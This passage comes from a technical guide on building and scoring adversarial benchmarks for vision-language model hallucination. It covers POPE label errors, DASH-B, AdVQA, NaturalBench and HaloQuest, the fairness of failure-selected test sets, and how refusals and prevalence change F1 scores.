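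Selecting questions that models get wrong further increases the share with wrong labels. For example, a set of 1,000 "no" questions might include 20 where the object is actually present, and a model might detect it in all 20. If the model also makes real mistakes on 5% of the other 980, it has 69 apparent false positives, and 20 of these, or 29%, are errors in the answer key. For a better model that makes real mistakes on only 1%, the share is about two thirds.

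*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found this pattern in POPE itself. It examined 137 questions on which PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, had reported a supposedly absent object. The object was visible in 25.5% of the photographs and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so only about half of the apparent hallucinations were clear mistakes by the model.

### A procedure for checking the labels

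The most important part of a good check is having two people look at each image, as in RePOPE. The steps below guard against the errors just described.

1. Define each object or finding in writing before anyone looks at the images. For X-rays, this includes deciding whether a barely visible pneumothorax counts, and whether one that a drain has almost cleared still does.
2. Have two qualified people answer each question separately, with "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". Don't show them the original label or any model's answer, since either could sway them.
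3. Check the "yes" labels too. In POPE they were wrong far more often than the "no" labels, and they changed the ranking.
4. Check every question in the adversarial subset. If there are too many, check a random sample, and make it large enough to be useful. A sample of 100 without a single error is still compatible with an error rate of 3%.
5. Let the two people discuss their disagreements, and bring in a third if they can't agree. Correct the wrong labels and move the ambiguous questions to a separate list.
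6. Score every model again on the corrected labels, and report the number of corrections and removals in each subset along with the remaining "yes" and "no" cases.

Checking only the questions on which the model and the label disagree saves time, but it can only raise the model's score. It finds the labels that unfairly count against the model and misses those that unfairly help it. For example, if a scooter is labeled "motorcycle" and the model makes the same mistake, nobody looks at the picture again.

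The separate list in the fifth step matters more for high-risk questions than it did for POPE. Neuhaus and Hein had good reason to drop the questions about teddy bears, because those questions have no clearly right answer. But hospitals still see patients with borderline X-rays, and a test that leaves out those X-rays is easier than real use. The tester should keep them to measure whether the model declines to answer.

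The last step matters because corrections upset the balance between "yes" and "no" questions. POPE's adversarial subset had 1,500 of each before correction, and 1,187 "yes" and 1,497 "no" questions afterward. Neuhaus and Hein warn that this imbalance may bias accuracy on the corrected set.

Medical labels need additional care because a finding that a caption doesn't mention may still be in the image. For most of ProbMed's images, GPT-4 extracted the findings from captions in published papers, which authors write to point out what interests them. Yan and colleagues had a medical postdoc and a medical graduate student review 1,090 questions with their answers, and the reviewers judged 97.8% of them correct. This is a good result for an automatic method, but it is an average over all types of question. The error rate could be higher for the invented conditions, where an omission from the caption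 is most likely to mislead. For those, it would be safer to have radiologists read the images, or to use a more sensitive scan of the same patient, such as a CT scan taken soon after the X-ray.

Software can also label the objects in everyday photographs. Li and colleagues rebuilt POPE with SEEM, a tool that outlines and names the objects in an image, and MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial subset dropped from 71.4% to 62.7%. They attribute the drop to harder questions, because SEEM divides images more finely. Labeling errors by SEEM would also lower the score, and only a human check could separate the two causes.

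### Harder absent objects

Augustin and colleagues built a search for errors that couldn't be predicted from a table of co-occurrences. For each of 380 objects, they had a language model describe 50 scenes that might lead a VLM to report the object when it was absent. An image generator turned each description into a picture, which the researchers adjusted until the VLM answered "yes" and a separate object detector didn't detect the object.

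They then used these pictures to search a web-scale collection for similar real photographs and kept the ones that also fooled the VLM. They looked for more photographs like each one they kept, to make sure the error was systematic. A simpler variant searched directly with the written descriptions. Together, the two variants found more than 950,000 photographs that misled PaliGemma or one of two LLaVA models.

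Some of the results make sense, such as PaliGemma reporting a fireboat in photographs of water cannons. Others involve pairings that would not appear in any co-occurrence table. PaliGemma reported leopards in photographs of beads, and a LLaVA model reported dams in pictures of cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench.

Augustin and colleagues built a test called DASH-B from this collection. They took photographs that had fooled two further models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and had two people confirm that the object was absent. This left 1,341 photographs covering 70 objects, and they added about as many that do contain the object. The next table compares specificity, the share of absent objects that a model correctly identifies as absent, for three models that were not used to choose the images.

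| Model | Specificity on POPE | Specificity on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small model of the time, did best on DASH-B, with 76.7%. All of these results are from early 2025.

DASH-B contains only images that Augustin and colleagues found by searching an enormous collection for ones that fool models, so PaliGemma2-3B's 59% false-alarm rate on it doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. The benchmark shows that such images exist and that different models share the same weaknesses. To estimate how often false alarms will occur in use, a tester needs a representative sample of the images that users will submit.

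Developers can also train a model to do better on a test like this. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma further on photographs found by the same search, leaving out those in DASH-B. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B and fell slightly on POPE, from 87.2% to 86.4%. A hospital or app developer that builds its own adversarial questions should therefore not share them with the model's supplier. Otherwise, a better score the next year may only mean that the supplier trained the model on those questions.

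Other objects in the picture can also be used to make questions harder. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) extended POPE to colour, material and shape, and added a rule that borrows an attribute from a neighbouring object. If a photograph shows a green tree behind a road sign that isn't green, the question is whether the sign is green. InstructBLIP answered 72% of the attribute questions correctly when the false attributes were random and 64% when they came from the same image. Pham and Schott's table shows that this was the hardest setting only for InstructBLIP, although they describe it as the hardest for all three of their models. LLaVA did slightly worse when attributes and objects were chosen by co-occurrence.

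The rule is still worth copying for high-risk questions, because people often photograph similar things side by side. If a picture shows two bottles and only the left one is warfarin, the tester can ask whether the right one is. The model may read the word "warfarin" correctly but attach it to the wrong bottle. Similarly, if an X-ray shows a pneumothorax on one side, the tester can ask whether there is one on the other side.

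### Whether POPE still separates current models

POPE scores are now too high and too close together to be of much use in choosing a model. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, from LLaVA-1.5-7B, released in 2023, to the much larger and newer Qwen3-VL-32B. All seven scored between 94% and 98% accuracy on POPE.

They also made a harder kind of "no" question. They took photographs that contained the object, used Gemini-3 to replace it with something unrelated, and asked the original question again. The rest of the scene still suggests the object, but the right answer is now "no". The table shows the six models for which they report both results.

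| Model | Accuracy on POPE | Still says "yes" after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 27% |

The models' scores are four percentage points apart on POPE and 36 points apart after the replacement. InternVL3-8B has the best score on POPE but is wrong on more than a third of the edited photographs, and the smallest Qwen model does better than the largest. A tester who uses this method has to check the edited images as carefully as any other labels, because if the editor replaces one cup and leaves another on the shelf, the correct answer is still "yes".

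The adversarial subset may be slightly less saturated than POPE as a whole. With Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, the 17 models they tested had F1 scores of 83.5% to 93.1% on the adversarial subset, compared with 92.1% to 95.9% on the random one. Those models were available in early 2025, and the range has probably narrowed since. Neuhaus and Hein say that correcting the labels does little to reduce saturation, and they recommend using DASH-B alongside POPE.

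Researchers still use POPE. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a detector that flags hallucinated answers. This different use requires some wrong answers to detect, which the older and smaller open models in the paper's experiments still give.

POPE scores are also not always comparable. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, uses a larger version of POPE with 27,000 questions about images from three collections. It adopts the RePOPE corrections for the MSCOCO part, but those corrections don't cover the other two collections. Readers comparing two POPE scores should check that both use the same images, subset and labels.

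## Building adversarial sets with human writers, paired images and false premises

POPE's rules only produce questions about whether something is in the picture. People also ask how many tablets are left in a packet, which of two bottles is the warfarin, or what is written on the last line of a label, and a table of co-occurring objects is little help in finding hard questions like these. Researchers have instead found them by asking people to make a model fail, matching pairs of similar images, writing questions that assume something false, and adding irrelevant material to ordinary questions.

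### Writers who try to make the model fail

Researchers used this method for text before they applied it to images. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), writers tried to write questions that people could answer but a question-answering system could not, and an interface showed them the system's predictions as they edited. Two teams did the same for images in 2021.

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) showed paid online workers a photograph and had them write questions about it for MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge. Each worker kept writing questions until the model got one wrong or ten attempts had failed. Two other workers then checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question could be answered from the image but not without it. A third worker broke ties. The researchers then collected ten human answers to each question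 that passed these checks, with "unanswerable" as an option.

One photograph shows a cat wearing a tie. A question in VQA v2, the standard test of the time, is whether the cat looks happy, and three models correctly answered no. The worker asked how many cartoon drawings are on the tie. There are four, but the models answered one, one and two.

Workers needed about five attempts and four minutes to find a failure that others confirmed. The resulting set, AdVQA, has 28,522 questions. People scored 91% on its test portion, while the twelve image-and-text models that the workers had not targeted scored between 25% and 34%. Eleven of them had scored at least 58% on VQA v2. These models are several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the procedure is still usable.

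Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) ran three rounds of question writing for *Adversarial VQA* and retrained the models on the collected failures after each round. Retraining didn't make the models harder to fool, as writers needed about 1.6 attempts per image in both the first round and the last.

Writers also learn which kinds of questions the model gets wrong and keep asking them. Li, Lei and colleagues examined 300 questions from each round and found that the share involving counting rose from 23% to 35%. If the writers for a medicine-label test discover that the model can't count tablets, they may write few questions about doses.

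Looking for questions that a model gets wrong can also skew the balance of answers. On AdVQA's yes/no questions, always answering "no" would score 62%, more than the 56% of VisualBERT, one of the better models tested. This is probably because the target model tended to answer "yes", so it more often got questions wrong when the answer was "no". For a hospital, the biggest obstacle is finding the writers, since only someone who can read an X-ray can tell when the model has misread it.

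A model can also write the questions. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a questioner model by rewarding it for valid, varied questions that the target model got wrong. With a small Qwen model in both roles, the target gave wrong answers to 32% of the untrained questioner's valid questions. This rose to 51% after the questioner was trained on existing hard questions and then with the reward. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the questions were valid and the answers correct, and people agreed with it 80% of the time on validity and 75% on correctness. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, and it may be enough for comparing questioners, but it is far too low for an answer key on high-risk questions. The method is better suited to suggesting weaknesses, which people can then use to write and check questions.

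### Measuring whether a question is hard only for models

A model may get a question wrong because the question itself is bad. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which has two correct answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi. They developed a measure called AdvScore to separate such questions from ones that skilled people answer correctly and models don't.

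AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. From a table of who answered what correctly, it estimates a skill for each person and model, and a difficulty and a discriminability for each question. Discriminability is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−discriminability × (skill − difficulty)))

The margin is the chance for a typical skilled person minus the chance for a typical skilled model. The score is then

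AdvScore = margin / (1 + expert disagreement) × (1 + bonus)

where the bonus lies between 0 and 1 and grows with discriminability.

Suppose a question has difficulty 1, skilled people have skill 2 and skilled models have skill 0. If discriminability is 1, people have a 73% chance of answering correctly and models have a 27% chance, so the margin is 0.46. With an expert disagreement of 0.05 and a bonus of 0.63 for this discriminability, the score is 0.72. If the question is so ambiguous that discriminability is only 0.1, the chances are 52% and 48%, and the score drops to about 0.05.

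In that second case, the small margin keeps the score down. The discount for disagreement has almost no effect, because the formula measures disagreement by how much the experts' predicted chances differ, and on a badly ambiguous question these are all about one half. To find ambiguous questions, a tester should therefore look at the experts' actual answers.

Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four sets of text questions with ten models. The set from *Trick Me If You Can* had the highest score of the four in 2020, but its score had fallen sharply by 2024. Two others have had negative scores since 2022, so they are now easier for models than for people. Sung and colleagues' own set, AdvQA (text only, and unrelated to AdVQA), came out best with 0.31. This is weak evidence for their method, because they had expert editors filter the questions and gave prizes to the writers with the highest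 AdvScores.

The measure needs many answers from skilled people, which Sung and colleagues list as a limitation. A hospital with five radiologists can't estimate these curves reliably, but it can still record, for each question, the share of radiologists who got it right minus the share of models that did. It can repeat this with new models each year to find out whether the set is still hard.

### Two images and two questions with opposite answers

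Each group in *NaturalBench* (2024) has two similar photographs and two questions. The answer to one question is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and the answers to the other question are the reverse. For the woman with two medicine bottles, a group could have two photographs of the same shelf, with the bottles' positions swapped in the second. The questions would be "Is the left bottle warfarin?" and "Is the right bottle warfarin?"

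*NaturalBench* started with Flickr30K, a public collection of captioned photographs. It looked for pairs in which both CLIP and another matching model, BLIP-2, matched a photograph with the other one's caption. This produced about 2,000 pairs, and annotators discarded about 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the captions. Two people answered each question for each image, and *NaturalBench* kept the question only if they agreed on the correct answer. It rejected a question about whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform because the riders in both photographs were. Including a second photograph collection and some multiple-choice questions, the English part has 7,600 image-question combinations, in 1,900 groups of four.

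A model earns a point for a question if it answers correctly for both images, and a point for the group only if all four answers are right. The next table shows the scores from guessing on the yes/no groups.

| Way of guessing | Single answers | Per question | Per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each time | 50% | 25% (½ × ½) | 6.25% (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) |
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
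| Answer from the question alone | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who ignores the images gives the same answer for both, so one of the two is always wrong.

These are the results for people and for five of the 55 models, including OpenAI's o3. The last column is the first column raised to the fourth power, which is the expected group score if errors were independent and all questions were equally hard.

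| | Single answers | Group score | Expected group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3% | 12.7% | 20.5% |
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2% | 2.1% | 10.0% |

BLIP-2 scores below random guessing, as a model that mostly repeats one answer would. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiplying the single-answer accuracies within a group gives about the observed group score, so their low group scores are not in themselves evidence that they ignore the image. They could still be repeating answers to some extent, because real questions vary in difficulty, which raises group scores and can hide the effect of repetition. The newest of these models date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

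*NaturalBench* argues that much of the problem is a bias towards certain answers. The paper adjusted each model's threshold for answering "yes" separately for every group, so that the model gave two "yes" and two "no" answers. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. This gain probably overstates the bias, because the adjustment relies on knowing that two of the four correct answers are "yes", which no user can supply. With that knowledge, even blind guessing gets one group in six right instead of one in sixteen.

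The images are hard because CLIP and BLIP-2 confused them. The team says the set doesn't target any particular model, but it may still be harder for the many VLMs that have a CLIP encoder. Developers can also train models to do better on it. After training on half of the set, GPT-4o scored 10 percentage points higher on the other half.

A hospital could pair X-rays of the same patient taken before and after a pneumothorax cleared. It could also pair two X-rays that both show a chest drain, only one of which shows a pneumothorax, so that a model can't succeed by spotting the drain. Good matches are hard to find for rare conditions.

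### Questions that assume something false or lack the evidence

POPE asks yes/no questions, so the model can answer that an object isn't there. Mistaken users often ask questions that don't offer that choice. For example, a patient with chest pain might ask "Which lung has collapsed?" when neither has, so "left" and "right" are both wrong.

*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) collected questions like this about real and computer-generated pictures chosen for being unusual but still understandable. Writers produced two questions per picture, one about something related to the picture that nobody could answer by looking at it, and one about a small detail with a clear answer. Language models wrote further questions from statements about the pictures that people had marked true or false. Existing VQA models then answered the questions, and reviewers removed or rewrote the easy and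 ambiguous ones.

The test portion has 608 questions:

- 304 have a false premise. One asks whether a man's earring is gold or silver when he isn't wearing one.
- 121 lack the necessary evidence, such as how many wheels there are on the back of a camper when the picture doesn't show its back.
- 183 are visually difficult but answerable.

All the open models that Wang and colleagues tested scored below 36%, and larger models were not reliably better. Like the other results from that period, these are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

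The answerable questions are essential. A model that replied to everything with "the picture doesn't show that" would be useless, yet it could be right on up to 425 of the 608 (70%), about twice the score of the best open model tested. Testers should therefore report each category separately, and count a high score on false premises as a strength only if the score on answerable questions is also high.

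The answers are free text, so they need grading. Wang and colleagues had Gemini extract the main point of each reply and compare it with reference answers. They report a correlation of 0.99 with human raters, which means that Gemini and the raters rank models in nearly the same order. It doesn't guarantee that individual grades are right, because a grader that gave every model ten points too many would correlate just as well. For high-risk questions, a qualified person should check at least the replies that the grader accepted.

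### Irrelevant text and images

Real questions often include material irrelevant to the answer. A photograph of a medicine bottle may also show a cereal box, and a message about an X-ray may mention an unrelated sprained ankle.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, added distractions to ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, to create the 8,100-question I-ScienceQA. They used an image generator to make landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects, and GPT-3.5 to write irrelevant or contradictory text. In one item, the statement that the Earth is flat comes before a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. The same questions without the additions serve as the comparison.

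| Model | Change after adding an unrelated image | Change after adding distracting text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| InternVL2-26B | −1.95 | −2.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.30 | −6.95 |
| InternVL2-2B | −4.60 | −9.05 |

The changes are in percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that text distracts models more than images do. But their text conditions left out models that require an image, so the questions in those conditions apparently came without pictures. The result may not hold for questions about an X-ray.

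When the researchers put an unrelated image next to the question's own picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 78.15% to 84.75%, and two other models gained more than 6 points. An unrelated image, such as an abstract painting, shouldn't help answer a science question, so adding it may have changed something else, such as the format of the models' answers. It would be safer to run a control with a blank second image before attributing the change to the image's content.

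As with rewording, a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers, so testers should report how many went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

The added material must also be irrelevant to the answer. A patient who had a pneumothorax last month is more likely to have another, so a radiologist would take a note about it into account. The sprained ankle is a fair distraction because it would not change a competent reader's answer.

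### The objection to selecting for failure

Choosing questions because a model got them wrong makes the set unfair to that model. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and they share 50 of those errors. If a tester keeps only the 100 questions that model A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. Keeping only B's failures reverses the result. Neither pair of scores reflects the models' accuracy on the original questions, which is 90% for both.

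On AdVQA, MoViE+MCAN, the model the writers attacked, scored 10.3%. When Sheng and colleagues trained the same design again from a different random starting point, it scored 26.6%, in line with the other models. About 16 points of the attacked model's deficit therefore seem specific to that one copy. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the writers partly overfitted to it, though they also mention that they could tune every model except the attacked one on AdVQA questions. All the other models also scored low, which indicates that most of the difficulty is shared across models.

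Models related to the attacked model are sometimes affected more strongly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied 18 language models on four text tasks. They used AFLite, an automatic filter that repeatedly trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions and removes the questions that most classifiers get right. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking, even though the researchers had trained the two separately for the task. Buyers today are closer to this situation, since many products adapt the same few base models.

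The choice of filter also changed how unrelated models ranked. On one task where most models had scored 80% to 90%, the strongest filter left none above 45%. The scores were so close together that a few questions could decide the ranking. Stronger filters also kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so ambiguous questions and wrong labels may collect in the filtered set, as they did in POPE's adversarial subset.

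*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), which supplied evidence for AFLite, argues the opposite. The best model's accuracy on one language task fell to 63% after filtering, a drop of 30%, while human performance remained high. It argues that the original scores were inflated because models had exploited regularities in the easy questions. Both accounts can be right, since filtering can expose a real weakness and still be a poor way to decide which of two models is better.

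#### Using several models to select

For each question, Li, Lei and colleagues randomly chose one of three models as the target. BUTD, an older design that was never a target, scored 19.7% on the resulting questions, and the three targets, trained on the same data, scored between 18.8% and 20.6%. The targets were therefore at no visible disadvantage, partly because each was targeted in only about a third of the questions.

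This doesn't remove the problem in general. In the example with models A and B, keeping every question that either one failed gives 150 questions, and each model scores 33%. The equal scores are correct, since each model is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 questions. But a third model that is also wrong on 100 of the 1,000, with only 60 of its errors among the 150, scores 60%. It looks much better because its errors weren't used to select the questions.

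The models also contribute unequally. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), which extends a text test for social bias, used three of its four models as filters, and ELECTRA, one of the four, got the most candidate questions wrong. If a set keeps every question that any filter gets wrong, it will mostly reflect the weakest filter's errors. Keeping only the questions that all the filters get wrong avoids this but leaves fewer questions, probably with a larger share of wrong labels. Phang and colleagues expect that combining filters would reduce the unfairness but not the excess of disputed questions. A buyer can reduce the unfairness further by using filters that it isn't considering buying and that, as far as anyone can tell, don't share a base model with any it is considering.

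#### Having people check the questions

Human checks are good at removing bad questions. In AdVQA, workers claimed 33,074 model failures, and validators rejected 4,552 of them, or 14%. Humans scored 91% on the rest, which is good evidence that people can answer them. But every remaining question was selected because one model failed it, and checking doesn't make comparisons between models any fairer. It also doesn't show how often users will ask such questions.

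#### Reporting an ordinary random sample alongside

Li, Lei and colleagues recommend reporting results on VQA v2 alongside results on their adversarial set. Theirs is the only reply that addresses how often errors occur in use, but it works only if the ordinary questions are sampled from that use. VQA v2 contains questions that paid workers wrote about everyday photographs, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate on blind people's questions about medicine or on one hospital's X-rays.

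A random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20, and each additional miss lowers recall by five percentage points. The hospital needs extra positive films to measure recall well, and the random sample to estimate how common the condition is.

A tester can sometimes combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose 5% of users' photographs show two similar bottles. If the model is wrong on 30% of these photographs and 2% of the others, its overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 3.4%. This calculation works if the tester collected the two-bottle photographs because they show two bottles. If the tester kept only those the model got wrong, the error rate on them would be 100% by construction, and the overall estimate would be too high. For high-risk questions, it is therefore better to use discovered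 failures to identify a difficult condition, then collect new cases of that condition without looking at the model's answers.

### Matching the construction to the requirement

None of these sets tests whether an answer stays the same when the question is reworded, whether confidence tracks correctness, or whether results are worse for one group of patients. The last column below lists what a tester should report or check for each requirement before relying on the result.

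| Requirement | Suitable construction | Needed alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Denies a likely but absent object or finding | Absent objects chosen by co-occurrence | Checked "no" labels |
| Handles difficulties that no rule predicts | Questions by writers who know the field | Human scores, and fresh cases of each weakness found |
| Changes its answer when the relevant detail changes | Two similar images with two opposite questions | Single-answer scores as well as group scores |
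| Corrects a user's false assumption | False-premise questions | Answerable questions of the same form |
| Recognises that the image can't settle the question | Questions without the necessary evidence | Clear images with the same questions |
| Ignores irrelevant material | Ordinary questions with and without added text or images | Counts of answers that changed in each direction |
| Keeps errors below a stated rate in use | Random sample from the intended use | Extra positive cases if the condition is rare |

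## Calculating and reading an F1 score

Once the questions and answer key are ready, the tester runs the model and turns its several thousand replies into a score. The calculation is easy, but the tester must first make harder decisions, such as how to treat a reply that is neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no".

### From replies to four counts

1. Fix which answer counts as positive before seeing any results. It is usually "yes", meaning that the object or finding is there.
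2. Sort every reply into "yes", "no", refused or unreadable, using a rule chosen beforehand.
3. Decide how refusals and unreadable replies will count.
4. Count the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and calculate F1.
5. Report the four counts beside the score, along with the number of refusals and unreadable replies.

The first step matters because F1 depends on which answer counts as positive. In the earlier example of ten X-rays, F1 was 0.67 with "yes" as positive. If "no" is positive, the four correct "no" answers become the true positives, and F1 for the same replies is 8 / (8 + 1 + 2), or 0.73.

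The second step is a common source of hidden errors. Li and colleagues used word matching to classify models' answers to POPE, and they admit that models sometimes reply without using "yes" or "no". If a rule records "no" when the first sentence contains "no" or "not", and "yes" otherwise, it will record "There is no doubt that this is a pneumothorax" as "no" and "I can't tell from this image" as "yes".

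One way around this is to restrict the reply. EvalScope's *POPE*, a version of the test in a public toolkit, tells the model to answer YES or NO without an explanation. This makes replies easy to read, but a patient won't add that instruction to his question, and it doesn't allow the model to reply that the image is inconclusive. Another toolkit, VLMEvalKit, provides results from both exact matching and a language model that extracts the answer. A tester can use both methods and read every reply on which they disagree, plus a random sample of the others.

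An unusual share of "yes" answers is a reason to read the raw replies. *ORIC* (2026), a test of objects in unexpected surroundings, reports that Llama-3.2-11B-Vision never answered "yes" on either POPE or ORIC's own questions. The model may really have answered "no" every time, but there could also have been a problem with the prompt or with how the answers were read, since Augustin and colleagues easily found photographs in which a Llama 3.2 vision model reported absent objects.

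The fifth step keeps readers from being misled by loose definitions. Li and colleagues write that precision and recall reflect how often a model correctly answers the "yes" and the "no" questions, respectively. This description is wrong, although their own figures follow the usual definitions. They give InstructBLIP a precision of 67.67% and a recall of 93.33% on the adversarial subset. The model therefore finds 93% of the objects that are present and correctly denies 55% of the absent ones, as its accuracy of 74.37% confirms. Anyone who relied on their description would conclude that it finds 68% and correctly denies 93%.

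### How refusals change the score

McLaughlin and colleagues calculated both of Gemma's scores, 93 and 15 out of 100, from the same replies by counting refusals differently, and there are other ways to count them. Suppose a model is given 100 X-rays, 50 with a pneumothorax and 50 without. On the 50 with a pneumothorax, it answers "yes" 36 times and "no" 4 times, and refuses 10 times. On the 50 without, it answers "no" 36 times and "yes" 4 times, and refuses 10 times.

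| A refusal counts as | TP | FN | FP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (left out) | 36 | 4 | 4 | 0.90 |
| "Yes" | 46 | 4 | 14 | 0.84 |
| "No" | 36 | 14 | 4 | 0.80 |
| A mistake | 36 | 14 | 14 | 0.72 |

Leaving refusals out rewards a model for avoiding difficult films, so that score means little without the coverage, which is 80% here. Counting refusals as "no" turns those on healthy films into true negatives, indistinguishable from correct answers. Counting every refusal as a mistake penalises a model even when nobody could have read the film.

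It is best to score a refusal as the answer that would have the same effect in the intended use. The hospital that sorts its queue sends refused films to the front, as it would after a "yes", so a refusal there counts as a "yes". For the woman with two medicine bottles, a refusal has no equivalent answer, so it is clearer to report the score on answered questions with the coverage, alongside the score with refusals counted as mistakes. Unreadable replies should be scored the same way but also counted separately, because a clearer instruction may fix them.

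### What always answering "yes" scores

A model that always answers "yes" finds every true case, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the prevalence. If the prevalence is p, then

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A model that answers "yes" to every question gets an F1 score of 0.667 on a balanced set such as POPE's, while tossing a coin would score 0.5. In Li and colleagues' tests, an early model called MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial subsets and to all but about one of the 3,000 in the random subset. It scored between 66.67% and 66.68% on all three.

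The F1 score for always answering "yes" rises with prevalence. It would be 0.90 on the set of X-ray questions where 81% of the true answers were "yes", but 0.10 if only 5% were. An F1 of 0.85 is therefore worse than always answering "yes" in the first case and very good in the second. *Evaluation* (2020), a critique of the usual scores, lists this failure to allow for chance among the faults of precision, recall and F1. The remedy is to print the score for always answering "yes" next to the model's.

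The share of "yes" answers is also worth reporting. On a balanced set it should be near 50%, although random guessing would also produce that share. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) found in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* that the share generally rose from random to popular to adversarial questions about one collection of photographs, and that it was already high when the model received no image.

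### Two models with nearly the same F1

Neuhaus and Hein's tables give all four counts for every model, so they show what an F1 score can hide. The results below are for two models on POPE's adversarial subset with its original labels.

| | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,402 | 1,195 |
| False negatives | 98 | 305 |
| False positives | 361 | 64 |
| True negatives | 1,139 | 1,436 |
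| Precision | 79.5% | 94.9% |
| Recall | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| F1 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

F1 is 2,804 / (2,804 + 361 + 98) for InternVL2.5-26B and 2,390 / (2,390 + 64 + 305) for PaliGemma2-3B. The scores are 0.7 percentage points apart, so a buyer might reasonably call them equal.

The two models make very different errors. InternVL2.5-26B wrongly reports 24% of the absent objects and misses 7% of those that are present, while PaliGemma2-3B wrongly reports 4% and misses 20%. If these rates carried over to other questions, the woman who asks "Is this the warfarin?" would be much safer with PaliGemma2-3B, which rarely confirms something that isn't there. InternVL2.5-26B would be better for a driver-assistance system that must not miss a cyclist, though neither model's miss rate would be acceptable.

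Some of the apparent misses are caused by errors in the answer key. With Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B misses 1% of the objects and PaliGemma2-3B misses 10%, while their false-alarm rates fall only slightly, to 21% and 4%. Their F1 scores move further apart, to 87.7% and 92.2%, but InternVL2.5-26B still has the higher false-alarm rate and PaliGemma2-3B the higher miss rate.

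A reader who has only the F1 score and the share of "yes" answers can often work out the rest. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of "yes" answers plus the number of true cases, so

TP = F1 × ("yes" answers + true cases) / 2

InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 58.8% of 3,000 questions, or 1,764. There were 1,500 true cases and the F1 score was 0.859, so the number of true positives was 0.859 × (1,764 + 1,500) / 2, or about 1,402. Subtraction gives the false positives, false negatives and true negatives. EvalScope reports both the F1 score and the percentage of "yes" answers, so a supplier who used it has no good reason to withhold the error rates.

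### The same models when the object is rare

POPE is balanced by design, but in most real uses the answer is usually "no". Let r be a model's recall, f its false-alarm rate (the share of absent objects it reports) and p the prevalence. As shares of all questions, the true positives are rp, the false positives are f(1 − p), and the true cases are p. Therefore

F1 = 2rp / (rp + f(1 − p) + p)

The next table keeps each model's error rates from the adversarial subset, with the original labels, and changes only the prevalence.

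| Prevalence | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.88 |

At 5%, 150 of 3,000 questions have the answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B finds 140 of those objects but also raises 686 false alarms, so about five in six of its "yes" answers are wrong. PaliGemma2-3B finds about 120 and raises about 122 false alarms, so about half of its "yes" answers are wrong. These error rates are higher because many more of the questions ask about absent objects, not because either model has become worse at recognizing what is in a picture.

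Which model scores higher also depends on prevalence. The two tie when about 52% of the true answers are "yes", and above that InternVL2.5-26B scores higher. PaliGemma2-3B's narrow lead on POPE therefore partly results from Li and colleagues' decision to use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions.

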